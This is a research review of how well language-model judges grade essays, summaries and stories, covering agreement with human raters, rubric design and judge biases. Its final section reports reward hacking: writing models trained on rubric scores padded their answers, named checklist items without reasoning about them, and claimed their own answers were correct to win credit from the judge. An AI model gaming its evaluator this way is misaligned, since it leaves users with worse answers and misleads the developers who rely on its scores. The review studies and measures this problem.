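*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports how far five judges agreed with people on single verdicts and on the ranking of systems. Each judge compared about 4,000 pairs of responses from nine systems, and people had already voted on the same pairs. The median kappa with the human votes was 0.22 for single verdicts, while the median Kendall's tau for the ranking of the systems was 0.67. The two measures have different scales, but a tau of 0.67 means that a judge put 30 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters. The best two judges each ordered 34 pairs the same way, and the worst ordered 21. All five ranking results were within the range expected if the judges' errors on single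 verdicts were random.

Averaging removes only errors that vary from text to text. If the judge in the example also favours some systems over others, and this adds a variance of 0.25, the correlation can't exceed 0.89 no matter how many texts each system writes.

Averaging over samples also doesn't help much when the judge and the raters understand a quality differently. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and LLM ratings of how chatbots behave. For guardedness, the correlation was 0.60 on single samples and 0.78 on each chatbot's average. For deference, it was 0.14 on single samples, and the averages also agreed poorly.

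### When judges agree with one another

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether a rubric that makes judges agree more with one another also brings their scores closer to people's. The question matters to developers who have no human grades and might check a rubric by agreement among several judges instead. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

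Claude Opus 5.5 first split most of the rubrics into sub-criteria; the medical rubric was already a list. Each judge then decided which sub-criteria each text in a sample met, and Han and Kim ranked the sub-criteria by how often pairs of judges disagreed. Opus read the texts the judges had disagreed on, along with the judges' reasons, and rewrote the most disputed sub-criteria, up to half of each list and never more than five. Han and Kim added examples of texts that clearly passed or failed where they could. As a control, Opus rewrote an equal number of other sub-criteria in the same way. Han and Kim used human scores only in the final comparison, which was on new texts.

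The table shows results with the original rubric before the arrow and results with the rewritten rubric after it. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. For agreement with people, the table uses Kendall's tau for summaries, Spearman's rho for dialogue and macro F1 for medical conversations. Macro F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives both possible verdicts equal weight.

| Texts | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
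|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 → 0.646 | 0.501 → 0.494 |
| Medical conversations | 0.375 → 0.362 | 0.681 → 0.659 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.659 → 0.685 | 0.730 → 0.735 |

On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with the experts did not detectably change, but the interval, −0.037 to +0.021, does not rule out a small improvement.

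The other two collections showed no clear effect of either kind. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a rise in agreement among judges only if it was at least 0.05, and the rise on dialogue was smaller. The rewriting affected only 15% of the test items in the medical conversations, so the experiment was unlikely to show an effect there.

The control suggests that the judges' greater consensus on summaries came from the choice of which sub-criteria to rewrite. Rewriting undisputed sub-criteria left the judges' agreement with one another almost unchanged. On all three collections, it also led to slightly better agreement with people than rewriting the disputed ones did, but chance could explain those differences.

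Judges can agree more without becoming more accurate. Suppose a sub-criterion for the Main Street essay requires specific evidence. Two judges accept the story about the bakery and three don't. The editor then rewrites the sub-criterion to require a figure or a source, and all five judges reject the story. If the teachers would have accepted it, the judges now agree perfectly, but the number of correct verdicts has fallen from two to none. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear wording, then settling its meaning with human grades or the raters' original instructions.

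In one of their side comparisons, the judges saw the unedited sub-criteria but still gave one score for each quality. On summaries, tau was 0.480, compared with 0.501 for the original wording, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement with people stayed the same on the other two collections. With these recent judges and short texts, listing the parts of a quality did not bring the judges' overall scores for it closer to people's.

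### A model in place of a human rater

Another way to test a judge is to replace one human rater in a group with it and see whether the group agrees less. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) did this with 631 responses by German students of economics and medicine, who searched the web and then wrote up to about 300 words on topics such as pilots' pay or an ear infection in a toddler. Two to five trained people had rated each response. The researchers replaced one person's ratings at a time with an open-weight model's and recalculated the group's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

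Baumartz and colleagues found that on 91 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a human rater without lowering alpha. As they note, this is a best case, because they tried about fifty combinations for each task, replaced each rater in turn, and counted a criterion as passed if any attempt succeeded. Only 14.6% of the combinations they tested did not lower alpha.

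Some of the successes are probably luck. If each attempt had a 3% chance of succeeding by accident and the attempts were independent, 150 attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since many use the same model, but a school should still test the winning combination on new answers before relying on it.

The test is also easier to pass when the human raters disagree. Human agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical ones. The raters' alpha was 0.04, close to chance, on whether an answer about energy saving reached a clear conclusion. Replacing the rater who differs most from the others can raise alpha even if only that rater was right.

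In the main part of the study, models could replace one person on 89 criteria and two people on 93. The higher number for two isn't evidence of better grading, because the models tended to agree with one another more than the people did. A group that includes two models can therefore have a high alpha for the same reason that Han and Kim's judges did.

Baumartz and colleagues also used a stricter method, the alternative annotator test, which compares both the model and each human rater with the rest of the group. The test gives the model an allowance because it costs less. A model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the human raters. At least one combination passed on 90 criteria, and 42% of all combinations passed.

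The human ratings in this study support combining many answers. On the energy-saving task, alpha was below 0.41 for five of the six criteria that make up the total score, but 0.65 for the total.

### Blind grading and approval of visible scores

The safest way to validate a judge is to have people grade the texts without seeing the judge's scores. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses such blind grades and reports the reliability of both a single reviewer and the reviewers' average. It also measures agreement on pass or fail, because a judge's scores can correlate well with the reviewers' even when they disagree about which answers should pass.

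A quicker method is to show experts the judge's score and ask whether they accept it. In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 score 100 texts, half creative writing and half reports, with rubrics written by another model. Three experts read each score and the reasoning for it, then decided whether they agreed with both. They accepted 90.3% of the evaluations overall and 89.3% of those for creative writing.

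This figure can't be compared with a correlation or a kappa, because an expert who accepts a 7 might have given a 6 or an 8 without seeing the judge's score. Suppose a blind expert would give five stories 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives every story a 7. The judge's approval rate is 60% if the expert accepts any score within one point and 100% if the expert allows two points, but its kappa with the blind scores is 0.

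Seeing a score can also change the expert's opinion. The judge's explanation draws attention to the evidence for its own verdict, and accepting that verdict takes less effort than working out a different one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this effect on a subjective task, labelling quotations. Annotators who saw Llama's suggested labels before choosing their own moved towards the model's choices. The same model's average F1 score rose by about 0.35, to 0.79, when it was measured against these new labels.

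Human raters influence one another too. The summaries that Han and Kim used come from SummEval, a collection in which three experts rated every summary in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, notes that alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. The experts may have corrected real oversights, but their second scores are not independent, so a reliability limit based on them is probably too high.

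Approval rates are still useful when a person will review the judge's grades in practice. If a teacher reviews every grade before a student sees it, the school will want to know how many grades the teacher changes. It should also have some essays graded by someone who hasn't seen the judge's grades, to find out whether the teacher is overlooking the judge's mistakes.

A compromise is to ask raters in advance for every score they would consider reasonable, then count how often the judge's score is among them. This lets raters express uncertainty without seeing the judge's answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines how to validate judges when more than one rating may be right.

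### Creative writing

Creative writing is the hardest case for all of these methods, because there is no answer key and readers often disagree. In 2024, Chakrabarty and colleagues introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no tests for stories, grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Experts applied the tests to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and to corresponding stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Claude model. Language models did poorly when they applied the same tests.

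*Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) kept the 14 tests but changed how the judge applies them. For each test, the judge analyses the new story and the *New Yorker* story, then scores the new one from −2 (significantly worse) to +2 (significantly better). It does this twice, with the stories in opposite orders. The new story passes if the two scores add up to at least −2, so it can be slightly worse than the published one on average. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the experts' rankings.

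| Judge | Yes-or-no answers | Comparison with a published story |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2 72B | −0.12 | 0.22 |

The best judge's accuracy at picking the better of two stories rose from 0.64 to 0.75. The sub-questions stayed the same, so the gain came from how the judge answered them. Evidently, a judge needs a clear standard for answering yes as well as good questions.

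The size of the gain is uncertain because Li and colleagues chose the pass mark by trying different values on the same stories. The results also depended on the number of levels in the scale. With Qwen2 72B, the correlation was 0.22 with five levels, −0.07 with three and 0.01 with seven, and there is no obvious reason for seven to do so much worse than five. A second collection gives better evidence because the researchers applied the method to it without further tuning. Accuracy there rose from 0.72 to 0.78. The reference stories in that test were GPT-4's, which experts had rated highest, so human ratings still helped to set the standard.

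*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with ordinary readers instead of experts. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories posted on a Reddit forum in response to writing prompts. In each pair, one story got clearly more votes even though it was posted later. The researchers balanced the pairs so that the longer story was no more likely to win. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten ready-made judges, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Small models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%, but a version that wrote out its reasoning before choosing reached only 72%.

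The 78% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a single human reader would pick the more popular story. LitBench also leaves out pairs with similar numbers of votes, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) leaves out pairs of creative texts that its human evaluators scored equally. Both tests omit some of the closest decisions.

A trained model that did well at predicting Reddit votes agreed only weakly with other readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained model picked the best and worst. Crowdworkers preferred the story it had picked as best 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, though Fein and colleagues take it as support for the model.

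The same model also did badly on other writing benchmarks. It was right on 68 of 144 pairs from the study that introduced the Torrance test, and about half the time on two much larger sets that consist mostly of edited drafts, though it reached 67% on a set of style imitations. A judge can apparently learn what one group of readers likes without learning to recognise good writing in general.

### Error or taste

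Readers may disagree about a story because some have made mistakes or because they like different things. The reliability limit treats all disagreement as error. Much of it probably is, since readers get tired, miss things and change their standards from one day to the next. Some research on creativity also suggests that readers share a standard. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that found extremely close agreement on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. If disagreement is error, the remedy is to train raters better and average over more of them.

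However, the usual method in that field defines a product as creative to the extent that experts independently agree that it is. By that definition, a story that divides experts can't be very creative, even though their disagreement might be a sign of originality.

Narayanan provides the clearest evidence that two groups of people can disagree consistently. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 SummEval summaries on four qualities, with the same instructions. Ratings from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's did.

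Using a larger judge didn't fix the low agreement with the crowdworkers. Across six models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The reliability limit doesn't reveal this problem. For coherence, it is about 0.9 for both groups because the raters within each group agree well enough with one another.

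The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written a summary. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on the source article and hardly at all on the system, even though they were supposed to be rating the summaries. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the two groups have different tastes. Narayanan concludes that the groups are not interchangeable, without claiming that either is right, and suggests that the difference comes from how the original researchers organised the rating.

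Readers can also agree about large differences in quality but disagree about small ones. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers graded Korean essays by students and by four language models. All three gave the students the lowest average total score, but they ranked the models differently. They also agreed less on creativity and natural phrasing than on the total.

Researchers could separate error from taste by having the same people grade the same texts twice, some months apart. Suppose two readers' scores correlate at 0.5. If each reader's first and second scores also correlate at only 0.5, all of the disagreement is error. If they correlate at 0.9, then 50% of the variance comes from quality that both readers recognise, 40% from stable personal taste and 10% from error. In that case, a judge that captured only the shared standard could reach a correlation of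 $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$ with one reader's scores, and a judge that also captured that reader's taste could reach $\sqrt{0.9} = 0.95$. LLM-Rubric predicted each user's satisfaction better with personal weights, which suggests that some differences between raters are stable.

If raters differ because of taste, an average can be misleading. For example, a strange story that half of the readers give a 9 and the other half a 3 averages 6, the same as a bland story that everybody gives a 6. A judge that gives both stories a 6 agrees perfectly with the average human scores, but it would be useless to an editor looking for stories that some people will love.

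A school can reasonably treat most disagreement about essays as error, because students need to know the standard in advance and their marks shouldn't depend on who reads the work. Teachers can agree on a rubric and discuss the essays they disagree on. For stories, researchers should keep each reader's scores and report the model's agreement with each group of readers separately.

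## Known biases of model judges, and whether sub-questions reduce them

A bias is an error that a judge repeats in the same direction across a class of texts, such as long essays or weak ones. Averaging many answers doesn't remove it. The table lists six biases that researchers have reported in model judges, with an example of each based on the Main Street assignment and a way to detect it.

| Bias | Example | Test |
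|---|---|---|
| Position | The judge sees two essays and picks whichever comes first | Swap the order and count how often the choice changes |
| Length | The student repeats the point about parking in new words, and the score rises | Pad essays without adding content and compare the scores |
| Own or similar writing | An essay by a language model beats an equally good one by a student | Have people and the judge rate the same unlabelled texts, then compare the gaps between writers |
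| Bunching in the middle | The best and worst essays in the class both get about a 4 | Compare the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of human scores |
| Severity | Every essay gets one point less than the teacher would give | Compute the mean signed error |
| Polish over substance | Elegant sentences without evidence beat clumsy ones with good evidence | Improve an essay's style but not its argument, then do the reverse, and compare the changes in score |

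Position bias is the simplest to avoid, because a judge that grades one text at a time has no second text to compare it with. This is true whether the judge answers sub-questions or gives a single rating, so sub-questions don't reduce the bias any further. If the judge answers sub-questions about two texts side by side, the order of the texts can affect every answer, and the designer still has to run both orders.

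### Marks pulled towards the middle

OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges on 761 assignments that university staff had already marked. The assignments came from 125 psychology students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. *AI in University Assessment* (OpRaise, 2026) gave the first results in May 2026, and *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gave the full analysis in October.

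The judges chose the same degree class as the human markers between about 35% and 65% of the time, depending on the university and the judge. A weighted average of the three judges' marks matched the human class for 63% of assignments at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Giving every assignment an upper second (60 to 69) would have matched 53% at Cambridge and 36% at Manchester Metropolitan, so the weighted average was only 10 percentage points better than that at Cambridge and slightly worse at Manchester Metropolitan.

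The judges did worst on the strongest and weakest work, as the average errors show.

| Human mark | Average error of the judges' marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

Some of this bunching would appear even with a perfect judge. The assignments with the highest marks include some that a generous marker overrated, and a perfect judge would mark those lower. If the errors in human marks are random, a 10-point gap between two human marks reflects, on average, a true quality gap of 10 points times the reliability of the marks. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between two markers on compulsory psychology units, which implies a true gap of about 5 to 9 points. Their judges showed a gap of only 2.5 to 3 points, so human error can't explain all of the bunching.

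Bunching marks together keeps errors small when a judge can't tell essays apart well. A judge whose marks correlate at 0.5 with human marks makes the smallest squared errors when its marks are half as spread out as the human ones. Stretching the marks afterwards can therefore make the errors larger. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks raised kappa from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut the average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. When Corsi and colleagues instead rescaled the marks to match the human average and spread, kappa reached 0.49, but the average error rose to 7.6 points.

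They also tried to prevent the problem with better prompts. Each judge marked a fifth of the assignments with 27 prompts, which combined three choices:

- no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric
- no help with calibration, the frequency of each degree class, or the frequencies plus a warning about bunching
- a direct mark, a review of each criterion before the mark, or a choice of degree class before the mark

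The full rubric helped none of the judges and raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. The class frequencies cut Claude's and Gemini's errors by about half a point, but the warning did not improve any judge further. Reviewing each criterion lowered Gemini's error, while Claude did best when it chose the degree class first. The choice of method made no reliable difference to GPT-5.4.

The best prompts for Gemini and GPT-5.4 had the judge review each criterion, but both models still bunched their marks. This is a mild form of splitting, since the judge considered the criteria silently in one call and then chose the mark itself. Corsi and colleagues also selected the prompts by squared error, which may have favoured prompts that bunched the marks.

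*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, August 2026) split the grading more fully. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, and a formula combined the seven marks using the course's weights. On every criterion, the models' marks were less spread out than the human marks, with standard deviations 28% to 76% as large. According to the researchers' statistical model, an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the language models, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67.

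The study's design probably exaggerates the bunching. Kay and colleagues chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, and each mark came from one person, so the highest and lowest marks include more than the usual share of marking errors. Even so, marking seven criteria separately did not prevent bunching.

Averaging the answers can even make the bunching of scores worse. If seven equally weighted criteria have the same spread and correlate at 0.5, their average has only 76% of the spread of a single criterion. This does no harm when the human grade is also an average, but it makes the judge's totals look bunched beside holistic grades. Yes-or-no questions have no middle answer, although their average can still fall in the middle. A wider spread isn't necessarily an improvement, as DeepSeek-V3's results in the EssayBench study showed.

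In OpRaise, the average of three model judges was no more accurate than the best single judge at any of the universities, because the judges' errors tended to go in the same direction. The judges agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

### Why some judges are harsh and others lenient

All three OpRaise judges were harsh on average, by 0.8 to 4.2 points depending on the judge and the university. In most of the August study's results, the judges were generous. Kay and colleagues show that the same judge can easily switch between being harsh and being generous.

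When GPT-5.1 marked each essay in a new chat with only the rubric, its total marks averaged 3.6 points below the human marks. When it marked the same essays with the same rubric one after another in a single chat, its marks averaged 7.3 points above. Between the same two setups, GPT-4o's average rose from 1.2 points above the human marks, a difference that could be due to chance, to 7.1 points above. Kay and colleagues suggest that the marks may have drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they did not test this. Supplying human marks as examples, with or without feedback, still left the average 2 to 5 points above the human marks. A school should use a new chat for every essay, or at least check that marks don't change with an essay's place in the marking order.

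Whether a judge seems lenient or harsh also depends on the mix of essays, because a judge that pulls marks towards the middle gives weak essays too many marks and strong essays too few. The OpRaise judges would seem almost 12 points too generous in a study of failing and third-class work, and almost 12 points too harsh in a study of first-class work.

Differences in the instructions can have the same effect. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave stories by people an average of 4.9 out of 5 for creativity, while human readers gave them 3.2. The readers' scale ran from "poor" to "excellent", but the judge's prompt defined a 5 as clear, strong evidence of creativity, which a story can show without being excellent. Missing context can lower scores, as may have happened when Llama graded English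 learners' grammar without being told that the writers were learners.

Sub-questions shouldn't reduce a model judge's severity, since averaging the scores leaves it unchanged, but they can show which criteria it comes from. GPT-4o gave marks up to 16 points too high for content and up to 8 points too low for presentation. Such errors partly cancel in a total, so the total can be close to the human one even when feedback on the separate criteria is poor. A designer can correct each criterion separately, but should measure the bias again after any change to the prompt or the model.

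### Length, vocabulary and complex sentences

According to the OpRaise report, the model judges gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had complex sentences or a wider vocabulary, while these features had a broadly negligible relationship with human marks. The University of Cambridge's news release about the report, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), said the judges rewarded "style over substance".

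The full analysis gives a different result. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each text, reduced them to six combined measures and used these to predict the marks. The table lists the three measures that reliably predicted the judges' combined mark and shows how many marks one unit of each added.

| Measure | Human mark | Judges' combined mark |
|---|---|---|
| Length and density of information | +0.98 | +0.84 |
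| Richness of vocabulary | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | +0.01 | +0.34 |

Human markers and model judges gave longer, denser assignments about the same number of extra marks. These extra marks affected the judges' ranking more because the judges' marks were less spread out. The clearest difference was in sentence complexity, which predicted only the judges' marks. But the estimate for human markers is imprecise (95% confidence interval about −0.32 to +0.34), so they may have rewarded complex sentences too.

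The six measures and the university together explained 11% of the variation in human marks and between 32% and 37% of the variation in each judge's marks. Random error in human marks accounts for some of this gap. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.5, the same measures would explain about 22% of the variation in true quality, still well below the figures for the judges. The judges seem to depend more on measurable features of the prose than the human markers do.

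Longer assignments may contain more good material, so none of this shows that padding an essay would raise its mark. In the HoWToBench damage test, repeating paragraphs lowered the scores.

In principle, sub-questions should reduce the biases towards length and polish. A judge that has to decide whether an example supports a claim should be less likely to reward how well the sentence is written. But a checklist of things to include can create a new bias towards length, because every extra paragraph is another chance to satisfy an item. OpRaise doesn't settle whether sub-questions reduce these biases, because Claude and Gemini had no rubric in the main test and GPT-5.4 had only a summary of the grade boundaries. A direct test would use both sub-questions and a single rating to grade pairs of essays that differ only in style or only in argument.

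### When the rubric favours model prose

A rubric can favour polished writing whether a person or a model applies it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored six school students' essays and 24 essays by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The model essays averaged 71.8 and the student essays 53.4, a lead of 18.4 points. The table shows where the lead came from.

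| Criterion (maximum score) | Students | Models | Effect on the models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.3 | 10.0 | +4.7 |
| Register suited to the genre (5) | 1.4 | 4.9 | +3.5 |
| Complete paragraph structure (5) | 2.1 | 4.6 | +2.5 |
| Sentence construction (10) | 7.0 | 9.2 | +2.2 |
| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.9 | 3.9 | +2.1 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.4 | 1.4 | −3.1 |
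| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.9 | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| Creative expression (10) | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Eight other criteria (40) | 26.1 | 34.5 | +8.5 |

Spelling and register produced 4.7 points of the lead, or 45%. Model essays got full marks for spelling in every rating, which meant that fewer than 1% of their words had errors. A student with a good spellchecker could recover most of the 4.7 points without changing the essay's ideas. The rubric also gave half of its points to expression, while the official Korean framework that the readers adapted gives it 10 out of 45.

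Leaving out the scores for spelling and register, the models would still be about 10 points ahead out of 85, partly because their essays gave more evidence and dealt better with opposing views. The lead was 25 points for elementary-school essays and 9 for high-school essays. The sample is very small. The readers had written the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch were by models, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. Those guesses may have influenced the scores.

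The readers disagreed most about the qualities the students did best on. For natural phrasing, one reader scored every model above the students, another scored the students above every model, and the third scored the students the same as GPT-4o and above the other models. For creative content, two readers gave the students the highest average and the third gave it to Qwen2. The intraclass correlation for a single reader was between 0.09 and 0.19 on natural phrasing and the two creativity criteria, compared with 0.61 for the total score.

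This is a problem for anyone trying to improve a rubric by removing unreliable questions. Dropping those three criteria would increase the models' lead from 18 points out of 100 to 23 out of 75. The remaining questions would be easier to answer consistently, but they would also give more weight to what language models already do well. A designer should check which writers gain from each question before removing it.

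### Judges' preference for model-written stories

Tutone and colleagues found that a judge can favour model-written fiction even when it scores each quality in a separate call. They collected 100 stories that people posted on Reddit and 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Llama 3.3 70B scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including originality, surprise and overall creativity, and 115 people rated the same stories. Neither the people nor the judge was told who had written them.

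Averaged over the 11 qualities, the judge put the model stories ahead by 0.40 points and the human raters put them ahead by 0.14. The raters' preference was statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration, while the judge's was significant for all 11. On six qualities, including originality and creativity, the judge gave every model story a perfect 5.

Overall creativity is a poor example of the bias, because the judge's gap was 0.10 points and the people's was 0.11. The judge's gap was statistically significant because its scores hardly varied. However, the judge already gave human stories an average of 4.9, which left little room for a larger preference to show. The bias is clearer for novelty, where the judge's gap was 0.70 and the people's was 0.15.

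The human ratings also have weaknesses. Participants could read the stories in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini had translated the human-written stories into Italian, so many participants may have read those stories in a model's prose, which could have hidden some of the differences in style. Each story also got only about two human ratings.

Tutone and colleagues scored each quality in a separate call because, in early trials, scores from a single call were too strongly correlated. Separate calls may have reduced this halo effect, but they didn't remove the judge's preference for model stories. The judge also agreed poorly with the readers on how to rank the human-written stories. Its highest Kendall's tau with them was 0.31, for elaboration, and its tau for surprise was 0.01.

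More than one judge shows this bias. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories in which a person wrote the better story and a language model wrote the worse one. The reward models did significantly worse on these pairs than on pairs in which language models wrote both stories.

Llama wrote none of the stories in the first study, so it wasn't recognising its own work. Models may like one another's prose because similar training shapes both how they write and what they prefer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested part of that explanation with small models at several stages of training. The later stages made the models' stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when judging. If larger models behave the same way, the preference must have another source.

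People don't always prefer human writing either. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) compared ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition with ten GPT-4o stories on the same premises. Readers recognised the GPT-4o stories as kitschy without knowing their origin, even when they liked them better. A sub-question about sentimentality might therefore give a different result from a question about enjoyment, and a designer has to decide which matters more.

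### Training a writer on rubric scores

Small biases in a judge become more serious when developers use its scores to train a writing model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes responses like the highest-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model has learned to produce whatever scores well, including anything that scores well only because of mistakes in the rubric or the judge.

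*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes what happened when researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its weighted score on a checklist. Its score on a medical benchmark that used the same kind of checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to test whether an answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

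The researchers could see the cause before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Such a rubric rewards mentioning relevant items more than making the right decision.

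They then grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria and avoided a specified failure, which is the same idea as a minimum requirement in essay grading. A model trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the benchmark. Both scores are better than with the simple sum, but the first is still well below the untrained model's.

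A better judge doesn't fully solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare a model's medical answers before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Here a holistic comparison revealed a fault that the detailed rubric had missed.

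Some writing models learn to influence the judge directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes trained models that gained credit by claiming their answers were correct. Their scores fell when a stricter prompt ruled out credit for such claims and required a supporting quotation for each content criterion, so a more demanding form of sub-question did help in this case. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found a similar habit in creative writing. A writing model trained on a reward model's single numerical score produced responses 45% longer than one trained with a generative reward model, with about seven times as much unnecessary explanation or self-praise. The two writing models also had different training algorithms, so the form of the score may not be the only cause.

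*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect the problem during training. A stronger judge from another model family grades the same responses as the training judge, on prompts unlike those used in training. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the writer is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant difference in severity can't produce that pattern. But the check can miss a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for model-like prose.

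In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on summed rubric scores raised Qwen3-4B's WritingBench score from 49.2 to 64.6. Two model judges that did not see the rubrics preferred the original model's writing in 0% and 1.4% of comparisons. These results are more encouraging than those in medicine because writing did not show the same collapse, but no human readers judged the writing.

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) trained small writing models on rubrics that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote for each request. Qwen3-32B also scored the responses, and the writing models received the rubric before they began. The 4-billion-parameter version's WritingBench score rose from 0.68 to 0.86, higher than any of the larger general models in the comparison, including Qwen3-32B at 0.79. WritingBench also scores texts on criteria written for each request, so some of the gain may come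 from learning to satisfy that kind of list. Zhao and colleagues also had four other model judges and four human experts assess the writing models, and concluded that the improvement is robust across evaluators.

In the LitBench experiment, crowdworkers preferred the model's top-scoring stories to its lowest-scoring ones only 56% of the time. This is a reason for caution, although the experiment selected stories instead of training a writer. Developers who train on rubric scores should have people compare unlabelled texts from several stages of training, and stop training when the score keeps rising but readers no longer prefer the newer texts.
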